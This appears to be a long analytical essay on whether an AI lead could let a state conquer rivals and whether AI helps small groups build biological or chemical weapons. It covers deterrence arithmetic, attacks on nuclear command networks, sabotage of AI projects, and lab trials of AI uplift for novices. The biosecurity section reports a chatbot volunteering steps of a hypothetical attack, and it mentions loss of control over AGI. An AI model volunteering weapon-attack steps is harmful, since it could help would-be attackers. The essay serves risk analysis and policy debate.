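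The best evidence that China could get ahead is that some measures show almost no gap between the two countries. According to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026), Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 said the performance gap had "effectively closed" and the two countries had traded the lead several times since early 2025. In March 2026 the best American model was ahead by 2.7%. Stanford and Epoch measure different things, and a small difference in a score can still take months to make up. But if Stanford is right, one good idea or a long American pause might put China in front.

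A small gap makes it more plausible that China could take the lead, but also makes it harder to hold that lead for long, which weakens the conquest argument. American companies would be close behind, with about five times as much computing power to catch up with.

### How quickly rivals catch up

Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone with enough chips can run them. Epoch AI found that the best of these open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. A government with no AI industry can therefore have models nearly as capable as the best public ones within a few months of their release.

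The four-month figure is uncertain because Epoch AI's other numbers imply a longer gap. It also puts the gap at 8 points on its index and says the frontier has been rising by 14 points a year, which would make the gap almost seven months. Part of the difference may arise because progress comes in jumps as new models are released. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that the answer depends on whether a lagging model is compared with the next frontier model above it or below it, and prefers to fit smooth lines to both groups. A reasonable estimate is that rivals are between four months and a year behind.

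Rivals may be further behind on models that nobody outside the companies developing them has seen. Companies already use unreleased systems for their own research, and a government that thought AI could win a war would presumably stop its companies from publishing anything useful. Rivals would then learn very little from open-weight releases.

A spy who copied a finished model, by contrast, would erase the lead in that model overnight, however many years the model had taken to build. CNAS advises Washington to prepare to steal or reverse engineer AGI if China gets it first, which makes sense only if CNAS thinks doing so could break a Chinese monopoly. China could do the same, and its laboratories already learn from American models by querying them.

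A country that stole an advanced AI model would still need chips to run it. With a fifth of its rival's computing power, it could run only about a fifth as many copies at the same speed, so its AI scientists might be as capable as its rival's but far fewer. Export controls on chips could therefore preserve an advantage even after the models had leaked. The size of that advantage would depend on how many chips were smuggled and on whether five times as many AI scientists make discoveries five times as fast, which seems unlikely if they all have to wait for the same experiments.

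A lead could also grow over time. RAND ran simulations in which AI speeds up AI research directly or early sales pay for more investment, and in some of them the leader's advantage compounded. Its researchers called many of the key factors "deeply uncertain". AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* argues that dominance requires a breakthrough its owner can defend, and that neither the United States nor China is likely to have one. The record since 2023 fits that view, because the country with most of the chips never got more than 14 months ahead. But that record will be a poor guide if AI starts to improve itself without much human help.

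### Four months against five years

Whether an AI lead is long enough to allow conquest depends on what the leader has to build before its rival catches up. On METR's measure, the length of tasks AI can do has recently doubled roughly every four months. At that rate, a leader four months ahead would have AI that can do tasks about twice as long as its rival's can. With a seven-month lead, the tasks would be a little over three times as long, and with a 14-month lead, about eleven times.

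If AI of a certain level can design a new weapon, and designing, building and fielding that weapon takes five years, a leader that starts today finishes in month 60. Its rival reaches the same level of AI in month 4, starts then, and finishes in month 64. The table shows what happens if AI shortens the whole process.

| Time to design and field the weapon | Leader has it | Rival has it | Rival's progress when the leader finishes |
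|---|---|---|---|
| 60 months | Month 60 | Month 64 | 93% |
| 12 months | Month 12 | Month 16 | 67% |
| 6 months | Month 6 | Month 10 | 33% |
| 2 months | Month 2 | Month 6 | Not started |

In every row, the leader has the weapon to itself for four months, but how well prepared the rival is when those months begin depends on how long the programme took. A five-year programme gives the rival years to notice new factories, work out what they are for and develop a defence, whereas after a two-month programme it may not know that the weapon exists.

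The example overstates both sides' abilities in some respects. It assumes that the rival has equally good factories and recognises what to build, and that the leader can field a useful number of weapons immediately. But armed forces normally need years to train with new equipment, and the leader's advantage might disappear in that time.

*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, gives an example of what faster science could do. If AI made undersea sensing research ten times faster by 2030, the field would make a century of progress by 2040. The last of America's twelve new Columbia-class missile submarines would then go on its first patrol facing detection technology otherwise expected 50 years after its planned retirement. A four-month lead would be worth more than three years of ordinary research. Pruet and colleagues offer the tenfold figure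 as a supposition, and they found very few measurements of how much AI speeds up science.

Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for RAND, expects superintelligence to emerge slowly, through a thousand small steps and at different times in different fields. He thinks many of its benefits will take years to arrive because people have to validate discoveries and manufacture things. He is probably right about submarines and factories, but his argument is weaker for software, which doesn't need a factory. A short lead is most dangerous where someone can use AI to attack or spy as soon as it is switched on.

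### Turning better AI into power

CNAS's main argument against automatic dominance is that a state with AGI would still have to make it do something useful, and do so more cheaply than the alternatives. Its report assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists and asks how the United States or China might gain or lose power from it. It looks at economic growth, influence over information, new military capabilities, loss of control, and political effects at home and abroad. The last two could easily weaken the first country to develop AGI. For example, a government whose AGI has put a third of its workers out of a job may be in a poor position to start a war.

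The authors describe their method as "informed speculation", so the report is more useful as a list of ways a simple story could be wrong than as evidence of what will happen.

Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's military effect depends mostly on how well armed forces absorb it.

A more basic objection is that the state might not control the system it built. Lord Browne, a former British defence secretary, argues in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* that superintelligence, unlike a nuclear weapon, would be a threat in its own right that no state could control. If he is right, a hostile state that built it first could not use it to conquer others. But his argument applies to systems far beyond human ability, and a state might still defeat a weak neighbour with a much less capable system that it could control.

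A disabling cyberattack needs the least hardware. If AI found flaws in an enemy's radars, air defences and military networks faster than the enemy could repair them, an attacker might blind a country for a few hours while moving troops or aircraft. The attacks on these systems would all have to work on the same day, without having been tested on the real targets. Defenders will also use AI to find and fix flaws, and nobody knows which side gains more. Even a perfect attack only gives the attacker time, so its value depends on having forces ready to use that time.

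Large numbers of autonomous weapons would be more useful for taking and holding ground. AI could pilot drones without a radio link for the enemy to jam, and one officer could direct thousands of them. The supply of batteries, motors, explosives and factories would limit how many could be built. China already makes most of the world's commercial drones, so an American lead in AI models might matter less than a Chinese lead in drone production. A Chinese lead in both would be a serious problem for its neighbours. The war in Ukraine suggests that these weapons could also help the weaker side, since cheap unmanned weapons have made large, expensive ones easier to destroy.

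Better planning might matter as much as better weapons. Pruet and colleagues describe traps that look attractive to anyone who can't see a certain number of steps ahead. Suppose a change to an army's supply routes seems safe for ten steps but leads to disaster at the twelfth. Planners who can see eight or ten steps ahead fall into the trap, while one who can see twelve sets it for others. A small improvement in foresight can therefore have a sudden effect. But war involves far more luck and hidden information than a board game, which makes it much harder to see twelve steps ahead.

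Finally, a country with a booming AI economy could coerce others without fighting. It could offer or refuse trade, flood another country's politics with persuasive messages, or threaten to cut off AI services that hospitals depend on. This kind of pressure has a poor record against nuclear-armed states. The United States and South Korea together have an economy about a thousand times the size of North Korea's, but they have not been able to make North Korea give up what it cares about most. Widening that gap to ten thousand times seems unlikely to change this.

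### Why nuclear weapons are such an obstacle

North Korea can resist because it could do terrible damage if anyone attacked it. Second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a first attack, protects a nuclear state. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, explained in an 80,000 Hours interview in March 2026 that an attacker could remove this capability by destroying all the victim's weapons at once, cutting the links between its leaders and their weapons, or shooting down whatever they launched.

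Destroying all of a state's launchers at once is much harder than destroying most of them. Suppose the state has 48 launchers and the attacker destroys each one with probability 0.99. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying all 48 is 0.99^48, or about 62%, which leaves a 38% chance that at least one survives. At 0.95 per launcher, the chance of destroying them all falls to about 9%, and on average two or three survive. To be 99% sure of destroying every launcher, the attacker would need a probability of about 0.9998 for each.

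The defender can reduce the attacker's odds just by building more launchers. With 96 launchers and a 0.99 probability of destroying each one, the attacker's chance of destroying them all is only 38%.

The assumption of independence would fail if the command system had a shared flaw. If every launcher waits for orders over the same network, one successful attack on the network could stop them all from firing. If the attacker has a 50% chance of achieving this, and each strike on a launcher still works 95% of the time when the network attack fails, the attacker's chance of escaping retaliation rises from 9% to about 54%. Adding launchers cannot bring that chance below 50%.

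Winter-Levy sees hacking as the most plausible way for AI to help an attacker, and the hardest to assess. America's nuclear command and communications include more than 150 systems, and some countries have command bunkers about 700 metres underground. An attacker would need to stay undetected inside these networks for a long time, and could rehearse only on a copy that might be inaccurate.

States have also prepared for the loss of their commanders. British submarine captains carry a letter from the prime minister with instructions for that situation, and the Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to trigger retaliation if an attack destroyed its leadership. A flaw in the main command network might not affect either. Shared flaws can also affect the attacker. If its software mistakes one type of decoy for a missile truck, it may make the same mistake across the whole country at once.

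### Submarines, trucks and interceptors

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. A searcher has to cover tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and seawater blocks radar almost completely. The boats are so quiet that they have occasionally collided with one another underwater. AI could help find them by combining faint clues from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites that look for wakes on the surface. But underwater drones have limited endurance, and the defender can sabotage sensors near its coast or play recordings of a submarine through a loudspeaker.

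Winter-Levy cites a study by Tom Stefanick which concluded that missile submarines should remain reliable for at least the next 20 years. I would trust that forecast if science keeps its usual pace. If AI made research ten times faster, 20 years of discoveries might arrive in two, although an enemy would still have to deploy the sensors at sea. Britain is more exposed to this risk than the United States. Its nuclear force consists entirely of submarines, and it normally keeps only one or two of its four boats at sea, so an enemy that could reliably find a single submarine would be close to disarming it. The United States has more submarines, as well as bombers and silo-based missiles.

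China and Russia also put missiles on trucks, which they hide under bridges and in tunnels and move at night. AI is better suited to finding these missiles, because governments already collect more satellite images than analysts can look at, and software can narrow the search. But a defender can cheaply hang netting over roads, build dummy trucks or drive faster, none of which requires advanced AI.

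Missile defence would have to intercept any missiles that survived. Interceptors have less than half an hour to track objects moving at 20 times the speed of sound and tell real warheads from decoys. According to Winter-Levy, Washington has discussed spending $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

Nuclear deterrence thus depends partly on cost. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) makes the best case that AI could change the costs. If a missile costs $1 million and stopping it costs $10 million, the defender cannot keep up. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while the rival still paid $1 million per missile, the state leading in AI could afford to build a shield. Pimpale thinks AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s. The leading state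 could then cover the Earth with radar satellites, follow submarines with drones and put tens of thousands of interceptors into orbit.

Pimpale's own evidence suggests a saving smaller than tenfold. He looks at two space companies that spend 28% to 48% of their money on research and development and another 21% to 22% on administration and sales. If AI did all of that work for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. To reach a factor of ten, AI would also have to remove roughly 70% to 80% of the cost of making and launching the products, which includes materials and welding. Pimpale replies that parts are expensive mainly because of the design and testing that go into them, and that military work carries extra paperwork. Both points are fair, and they might justify part of the additional saving.

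The leader could not hide such a programme either. Thousands of satellites and interceptors would take years to launch, and the rival would see them going up and could respond by building more missiles and decoys or attacking the satellites. A breakthrough in analysing images that a government already has is more worrying in this respect, because rivals might not learn of it until it was too late.

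Experts also disagree about whether an attacker would need to destroy all of an enemy's weapons. Many academics say that destroying 90% of them is pointless if the rest can burn down several cities. American policy has long aimed to limit the damage anyway, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. If AI reduced the expected number of surviving missiles from 300 to five, some leaders might be more willing to make threats. Whether they would actually risk five cities would depend on what they stood to gain.

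Efforts to protect second strikes carry their own dangers. A government that fears losing its command links may let junior officers launch weapons, or hand part of the decision to machines. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) describes the debate over automation. Supporters of automation say that faster weapons leave leaders too little time to respond and that AI could make early warning more accurate, while critics think automation would make nuclear war more likely. AI could therefore raise the chance of an unintended war even if it doesn't undermine deterrence.

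### Stopping the leader before it finishes

A country that expected to lose its deterrent would have a reason to act early. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of Scale AI, based a strategy on this in their paper *Superintelligence Strategy*. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, summarises the paper's premise as the belief that superintelligence leads to world domination. *Superintelligence Strategy* argued that no great power would let a rival get that far, so each would threaten to sabotage any project that came too close. It called the result "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

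Sabotage could escalate from hacking and corrupting a model during training to missile attacks on data centres. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists precedents including Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's atomic programme and American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's. It also lists American cyberattacks on North Korea's nuclear programme, a weaker precedent because North Korea still built a bomb. According to the paper, a stable balance requires each side to be able to see what the other is doing and sabotage it.

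Critics doubt both conditions. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, RAND, 2025) raised objections to the idea, which Mazarr restated in his later essay. In his view, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious point at which to attack. A state might also rush to finish before anyone could stop it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) likewise argues that the paper underestimates how hard it is to monitor another country's research.

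Observation seems to me the most serious difficulty. A missile silo is recognisable, but a data centre training a dangerous model looks much like one training a chatbot. If the important advance is a better algorithm, the building may not change at all.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025), which is more sympathetic to deterrence, warns instead that the balance would become very unstable if laboratories became good at resisting hackers and saboteurs, because the only remaining threat would be to bomb them. Better security would make a model harder to steal, but it could also remove the options short of war.

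*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies to critics that states would probably threaten sabotage whether or not anyone recommended it, so it makes sense to make those threats more stable. This is a reasonable reply to people who dislike the idea of sabotage, but it doesn't explain how a state would know when to carry out its threat.

Whether a state that is behind in AI would attack depends largely on how suddenly it expects to lose. Pruet and colleagues argue that if AI's benefits arrive gradually, the state does better to wait, because an attack would be damaging to it and the other side's advantage remains bearable. If a small lead suddenly becomes decisive, they argue, it may prefer to strike first. Because the state will act on what it believes, Mitre's warning that the race itself could start a war applies even if progress is actually gradual.

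Mazarr proposes that both countries promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. He would back the promise with better intelligence, continued investment to avoid falling far behind, and stronger protection for infrastructure and data centres. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes building controls into AI chips that could help a state show that its AI work will not undermine anyone else's nuclear deterrent. Such promises are hard to trust, and the chip controls would require inspections that neither country has yet agreed to allow.

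### Whether the leader would use its advantage

The usual evidence for restraint is that the United States did not attack the Soviet Union with nuclear weapons while it had a monopoly on them from 1945 to 1949. Winter-Levy says American leaders doubted that the public would accept such an attack and did not want another war or the blame for starting one. The United States also failed to get what it wanted in Vietnam or against the Taliban, despite its technical superiority.

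America's restraint during its nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 is a weaker precedent than people often suggest. America had few bombs for most of that period, so it gave up less by holding back than it would have later. It had also just dropped two on Japan, which had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. A hostile dictator might also worry less about public opinion than Harry Truman did.

A leader with a secret lead that might last four months could waste it by waiting, but attacking would mean risking the country on an untested plan. Lalwani asks whether an American president would believe an AI system that reported the locations of all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. I doubt it, and a president who did would still have to trust every other part of the plan. Pimpale thinks more accurate missiles with smaller warheads could cut the deaths from a disarming strike from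 millions to tens of thousands, which might weaken the moral objection but would not reduce the risk from a single surviving submarine.

Threatening another state takes far fewer resources than attacking it, and a state might get most of what it wanted by convincing others that it could win. But a victim with nuclear weapons can defy the threat to test whether it is real, and it will usually care more about matters such as its own survival than the state making the threat does.

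### A nuclear-armed rival

If China led the United States in AI by a year, it could gain a great deal from better weapons, faster growth and better intelligence, and might win a limited war near its own coast. To conquer the United States, it would have to destroy or disable American nuclear submarines, missile silos and bombers within minutes, and be confident enough of success to risk its own cities. A one-year lead would not come close to giving it that ability or confidence today.

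An AI lead might make conquest possible if AI made discovery and manufacturing many times faster and the United States was slow to notice. The outcome would then depend on whether AI threatened nuclear weapons faster than their owner could adapt. Winter-Levy thinks some limits would remain even if AI went from below human ability to far above it within weeks or months, because armed forces would still have to test and rehearse. Lalwani thinks governments should plan for the possibility even if they consider it unlikely. For a large nuclear power, conquest through an AI lead therefore looks like a remote danger that deserves some attention, mainly to command systems and the secrecy of submarines. Britain has less room for error because it has fewer submarines and no other nuclear forces.

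### A small neighbour without nuclear weapons

The argument is much stronger if the same leader's neighbour is a country of five million people with no nuclear weapons and no powerful ally. The leader then has to be ahead only of that neighbour, not the whole world, and a four-month-old open-weight model won't make up for the neighbour's shortage of chips, drones and soldiers. The leader can attack without risking its own cities, and if its first attempt fails, it can try again.

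Pruet and colleagues warn that if scientific AI requires enormous resources, some nations could become militarily irrelevant unless governments reach an agreement. RAND's *Strategic Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* argues that AI's rapid advance will frustrate countries' ambitions to act independently. In Israel, Erez Askal warned that a small state that runs its power grid and hospitals on the leading country's AI might have to give in before any fighting began.

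Large states have always been able to overrun small neighbours, so much of the danger of conquest has little to do with AI. But AI might reduce the attacker's losses. If drones replace soldiers, fewer of the attacker's people die in an invasion and its government loses less support. Some of the experts whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed feared that war could come to seem riskless.

AI may make the most difference after an invasion, during the occupation. America lost in Vietnam and Afghanistan because it could not control the population, and it had no cheap way to watch millions of people at once. AI surveillance could make that much easier, so those two defeats are weaker evidence that future conquests would fail. But nobody has tried it on an occupied country that was fighting back, and people who know they are being filmed can learn to avoid the cameras.

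A small country can use cheap drones to inflict heavy losses on an invader, and it can keep essential services running without foreign AI. Its best protection is probably still a nuclear-armed ally. It was already uncertain before AI whether such an ally would risk its own cities to defend another country, and its promise to do so will be less convincing if it fears the technology of the state leading in AI.

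## Whether AI gives small groups the means of mass destruction

A state that wants to conquer its neighbour needs better AI than the neighbour has, but a terrorist group only needs a model good enough to get it past the steps where earlier groups failed, even if everyone else has the same model.

In his annual speech on 13 October 2026, the head of MI5, Sir Ken McCallum, said that of all the ways people might misuse AI, he would "attach greatest weight" to its potential to change the threat from biological weapons. He said the danger was "not yet realised", according to LBC's *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail*. MI5 had caught terrorists trying to use AI to improve their reconnaissance and methods of attack, but he described no case of AI helping anyone make a biological weapon. He announced a new AI Threat Assessment Centre within MI5 to assess the risks as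 AI develops.

McCallum worried that AI might give dangerous knowledge to people with little training, and that it might generate new pathogens. The second ability would mainly help people who already have a laboratory and know how to use it. Most of the public experiments concern amateurs and biology, so much less is known about experts or chemical weapons.

### The steps to a weapon

A biological or chemical attack can kill on a large scale only if someone intends it, knows how to carry it out, gets the materials, has the practical skill to work with them, makes enough of the weapon and delivers it to the victims.

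"Most people don't want to do terrorism," the risk researcher David Manheim says in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, and those who do rarely have deep biological training. AI may slightly increase the number who want to, since it can, according to McCallum, produce radicalising material tailored to an individual. It could do much more to increase the number who have both the intent and the ability. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose one person in a million would carry out such an attack, one in 100,000 has the skill, and the two traits are unrelated. Of the world's eight billion people, 8,000 would be willing and, on average, 0.08 would also be able. If AI gave the skill to one person in 1,000, that average would rise to eight, with no change in the number willing.

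AI helps most with knowledge. Olvera writes in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* that a model can retrieve obscure details and connect ideas from different fields faster than any search of the literature. This may matter even if the same facts are already online, as sceptics used to reply, because someone who might well give up on finding, understanding and combining fifty papers may keep going if they can ask a question and get one answer.

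A small group needs someone to supply its materials, and a seller can refuse the order. Anyone can buy synthetic DNA commercially and pay outside laboratories to do parts of a project, and chatbots can help coordinate the work, according to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026), which relays a New York Times report. Governments can make materials harder to get, however AI develops. The United States has imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, which drew "tempered praise" from biosecurity experts, according to Homeland Security News Wire.

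A chemical weapon harms only the people exposed to it, so a mass-casualty attack needs a large quantity and an effective way of spreading it. A contagious pathogen can spread from person to person, so a group might need far less of it, which is one reason warnings about the largest death tolls concentrate on biological weapons.

A model can help plan an attack even if it can't carry one out. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, told the New York Times that a chatbot he was testing had volunteered steps in a hypothetical attack and was "answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it". Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that such answers reflect public information and do not enable real-world harm. Relman is well placed to recognise a dangerous answer, but his alarm doesn't show that an amateur could act on it. Outsiders can't assess the answers because publishing them would be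 irresponsible.

### Aum Shinrikyo and tacit knowledge

Analysts disagree most about practical skill. Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* compares biology to plumbing or surgery, which people learn by watching someone skilled and then failing many times under supervision. Much of what they learn is never written down. If this tacit knowledge is the main obstacle, a chatbot that supplies better instructions will not help much.

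The usual example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that in the early 1990s had plenty of money, university-trained scientists and its own laboratories. It tried several times to attack people with biological weapons and is not known to have killed anyone that way. But in March 1995 its members released a nerve agent on the Tokyo underground, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands. The agent was of poor quality and the cult spread it badly. A competent attack might have killed far more people.

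Sceptics conclude that if Aum's trained scientists could not make a biological weapon with years of work and a large budget, an amateur with a chatbot has little chance. But at least one of Aum's failures, the release of a harmless strain, looks more like a mistake that a good adviser could have corrected. An AI model might have pointed it out if asked. The cult also worked in secret and in a hurry, so it is hard to tell how much of its failure was due to lack of skill and how much to bad management.

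The anthrax letters sent in the United States in 2001 killed five people, and the FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at an army laboratory. If the FBI was right, one person with the right training carried out a deadly anthrax attack, which Aum's whole organisation could not do. This supports the sceptics' view that skill is important, but it also suggests that an AI model that could teach the skill would be very dangerous.

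*Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) argues that the issue is what a person can do at the laboratory bench, where work involves small decisions and failures, not how a model performs on a computer-based test. Until 2025, nobody had studied this with more than a handful of people.

### A trial with 153 beginners

In the summer of 2025, the non-profit Active Site gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience access to a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts for eight weeks (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). A statistician randomly assigned 76 of them to work with only the internet. The other 77 could also use the best large language models (LLMs, the type of AI behind chatbots) from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, the software that screens out dangerous questions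 and answers.

The participants had five tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, though they used a harmless virus. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

The main measure, which Hong and colleagues had registered in advance, was the share of people who completed the three central tasks. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without AI (6.6%) did so.

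The trial could easily have missed an effect that a security service would care about, so it is weaker evidence that AI made no difference than it sounds. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. Only nine people succeeded, which by their calculation gave the trial about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

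The other results favoured AI slightly. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks. The biggest difference was in keeping human cells alive and growing, which 68.8% of people with AI managed, compared with 55.3% of those without. The AI group also did this about six days sooner. At 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, more people in the AI group had got that far.

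Hong and colleagues combined the data from all five tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95% range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI reduced the chance of success, to 2.62. They estimated an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

Between the second and eighth weeks, participants using AI came to see it as less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, which fits the idea that some skills are easier to learn by watching.

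A terrorist would have a harder job than these beginners, because Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, let participants do the tasks separately, and did not require them to hide their work from the police. But the AI group had only four hours' training in using the models and eight weeks for the work, while a determined terrorist group could spend years.

### Small gains over several steps

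Analysts disagree about whether the estimate of 1.42 is reassuring or worrying, partly because small gains can multiply. Suppose a weapon takes five independent steps and a group has a 50% chance of succeeding at each. Its chance of completing all five is 0.5^5, or about 3%. If AI multiplies the chance per step by 1.4, to 70%, the overall chance rises to 0.7^5, or about 17%. At the bottom of the trial's range, AI multiplies the chance per step by 0.74, to 37%, and the overall chance falls below 1%.

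The effect depends heavily on how good the group is to begin with:

| Chance per step without AI | All five steps without AI | AI multiplies each by 0.74 | AI multiplies each by 1.4 | AI multiplies each by 2.62 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 0.7% | 17% | Impossible (over 100% per step) |
| 30% | 0.24% | 0.05% | 1.3% | 30% |
| 10% | 0.001% | 0.0002% | 0.005% | 0.12% |

Given the trial's range, a group with a 30% chance of success at each step could succeed overall as rarely as once in about 2,000 attempts or as often as once in three.

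That exaggerates the uncertainty, because the range describes one new task and all five steps are very unlikely to fall at the same extreme. The calculation also assumes that each step gets a single attempt, though a real group could often try again, and that AI helps equally with every step, including those the trial left out.

The assumption of independence also looks wrong. If AI made success 1.42 times as likely on each of the three central tasks, and the tasks were independent, completing all three would be about 2.9 times as likely. In Hong and colleagues' model, the figure is 1.32, with a range of 0.69 to 2.35. The gains may have failed to multiply because the same careful people tend to succeed at every task, or because AI helped less with the harder ones. Either way, 17% is probably too high even for a group that starts with a 50% chance at each step.

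Olvera does a similar calculation with seven steps. If each has a 50% chance of success, the chance of completing all seven is below 1%, and she argues that it stays extremely low if AI helps with only some of them. For example, if AI raised three of the seven to 70%, the overall chance would rise from 0.8% to 2.1%. An intelligence officer watching one such group would still expect it to fail, but a government concerned with every such group over the next 20 years would expect nearly three times as many successes and could reasonably be much more alarmed.

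### What held the beginners back

AI helps beginners far more on a computer than in a laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested people on eight sets of computer-based tasks relevant to biosecurity. Beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those who had only the internet. AI models working alone often did better than beginners using them, so the beginners were not getting the best results the models could produce.

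Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* gives the scores on one of those tests, which has 322 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. Experts averaged 22% on the portions they took, beginners using AI averaged 28%, and the latest models alone scored between 55% and 61%.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the Active Site trial with colleagues from SecureBio and RAND. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, they found that the models had often been wrong, so tacit knowledge may not be what makes the difference. One task required people to pick the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set, which takes reading and reasoning. The trial had counted 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials as choosing correctly. Only 12 went on to succeed, which made the work at the bench look like the main obstacle.

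But the participants' notebooks showed that many had requested the right pieces along with several wrong ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had used both the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt, so the success rate at the bench could have been as high as 41%, instead of 21%. That is an upper estimate, because people who got the design right may also have been better than average at bench work.

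Another result from the trial counts against the strongest version of the sceptics' argument. Experts had thought growing cells would be difficult because it depends on skills people normally learn from a mentor, yet more than half of the beginners without AI managed it. Tacit knowledge may still be a serious barrier in production and delivery, which researchers can't test realistically.

Rodriguez and colleagues say that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes the team found and handle badly worded questions better. This is a good reason to expect a larger effect in a new trial, but nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial of beginners using 2026 models, so the size of the effect is unknown.

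Other evidence from 2026 suggests the models still have weaknesses in laboratory work. The AI Security Institute found that they had become better at answering biology questions but still struggled to design a complete piece of DNA from start to finish, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026). This is compatible with Rodriguez and colleagues' result, since choosing from a supplied set is easier than designing from scratch. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that scientists use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory.

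In November 2026 OpenAI published a test of 100 routine laboratory tasks that require an AI agent to interpret raw results. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* explains that older tests built on figures from scientific papers may leave out the failures, unclear images and conflicting observations that real experiments produce. Someone troubleshooting a failed experiment needs help with that kind of evidence.

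### What the companies' thresholds mean

AI companies' safety policies require stronger safeguards once a model becomes capable enough to be dangerous. Under OpenAI's policy, a model rated "High" in biology could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI has treated its leading models as High since July 2025. It said at the time that it was acting as a precaution and had no definitive evidence that the first model it treated this way could give a novice such help.

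Anthropic's current policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers significant help in making known weapons for people with basic technical training. CB-2 covers help with novel weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes. In its June 2026 system card, which describes its tests of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the company said that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It still judged that the model had not crossed CB-2.

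These ratings often mean that a company can no longer show that a model is safe, rather than that it has found the model dangerous. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google strengthened their precautions because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training to develop biological weapons, according to Hindustan Times. Scores on written tests influenced those decisions, although the trial at Active Site shows that such scores can be far from what beginners achieve in the laboratory. The companies were still right to be cautious, because proof that an amateur can build a biological weapon would come only after one had done so.

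The companies also choose the thresholds and decide whether their own products have crossed them. British ministers have not told Parliament whether any department has its own threshold.

The AI Security Institute is the most obvious independent check on these warnings, since it has no AI model to sell. According to Hindustan Times, it reported in December 2025 that major models could reliably write protocols for making viruses and bacteria from genetic fragments. This is firm evidence that models can provide the instructions, but it doesn't show how many beginners could follow them.

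### A forecast from 2023

On 25 July 2023 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a US Senate subcommittee that AI could already supply some of the difficult steps in using biology to cause harm, but "incompletely and unreliably". In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) predicted a substantial risk that AI would be able to "fill in all the missing pieces" within two to three years unless companies and governments put suitable safeguards in place. This could greatly increase the number of people able to carry out a large-scale biological attack.

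The spoken version quoted in the Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* leaves out the condition about safeguards, which makes the prediction sound much bolder.

The three years in Amodei's forecast ended in July 2026 without any known attack of this kind. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* says there is also no public evidence that an AI agent has independently started a biological weapons project or made a dangerous pathogen. But the absence of attacks is a poor test of the forecast, because companies introduced safeguards and people who could carry out an attack might not want to.

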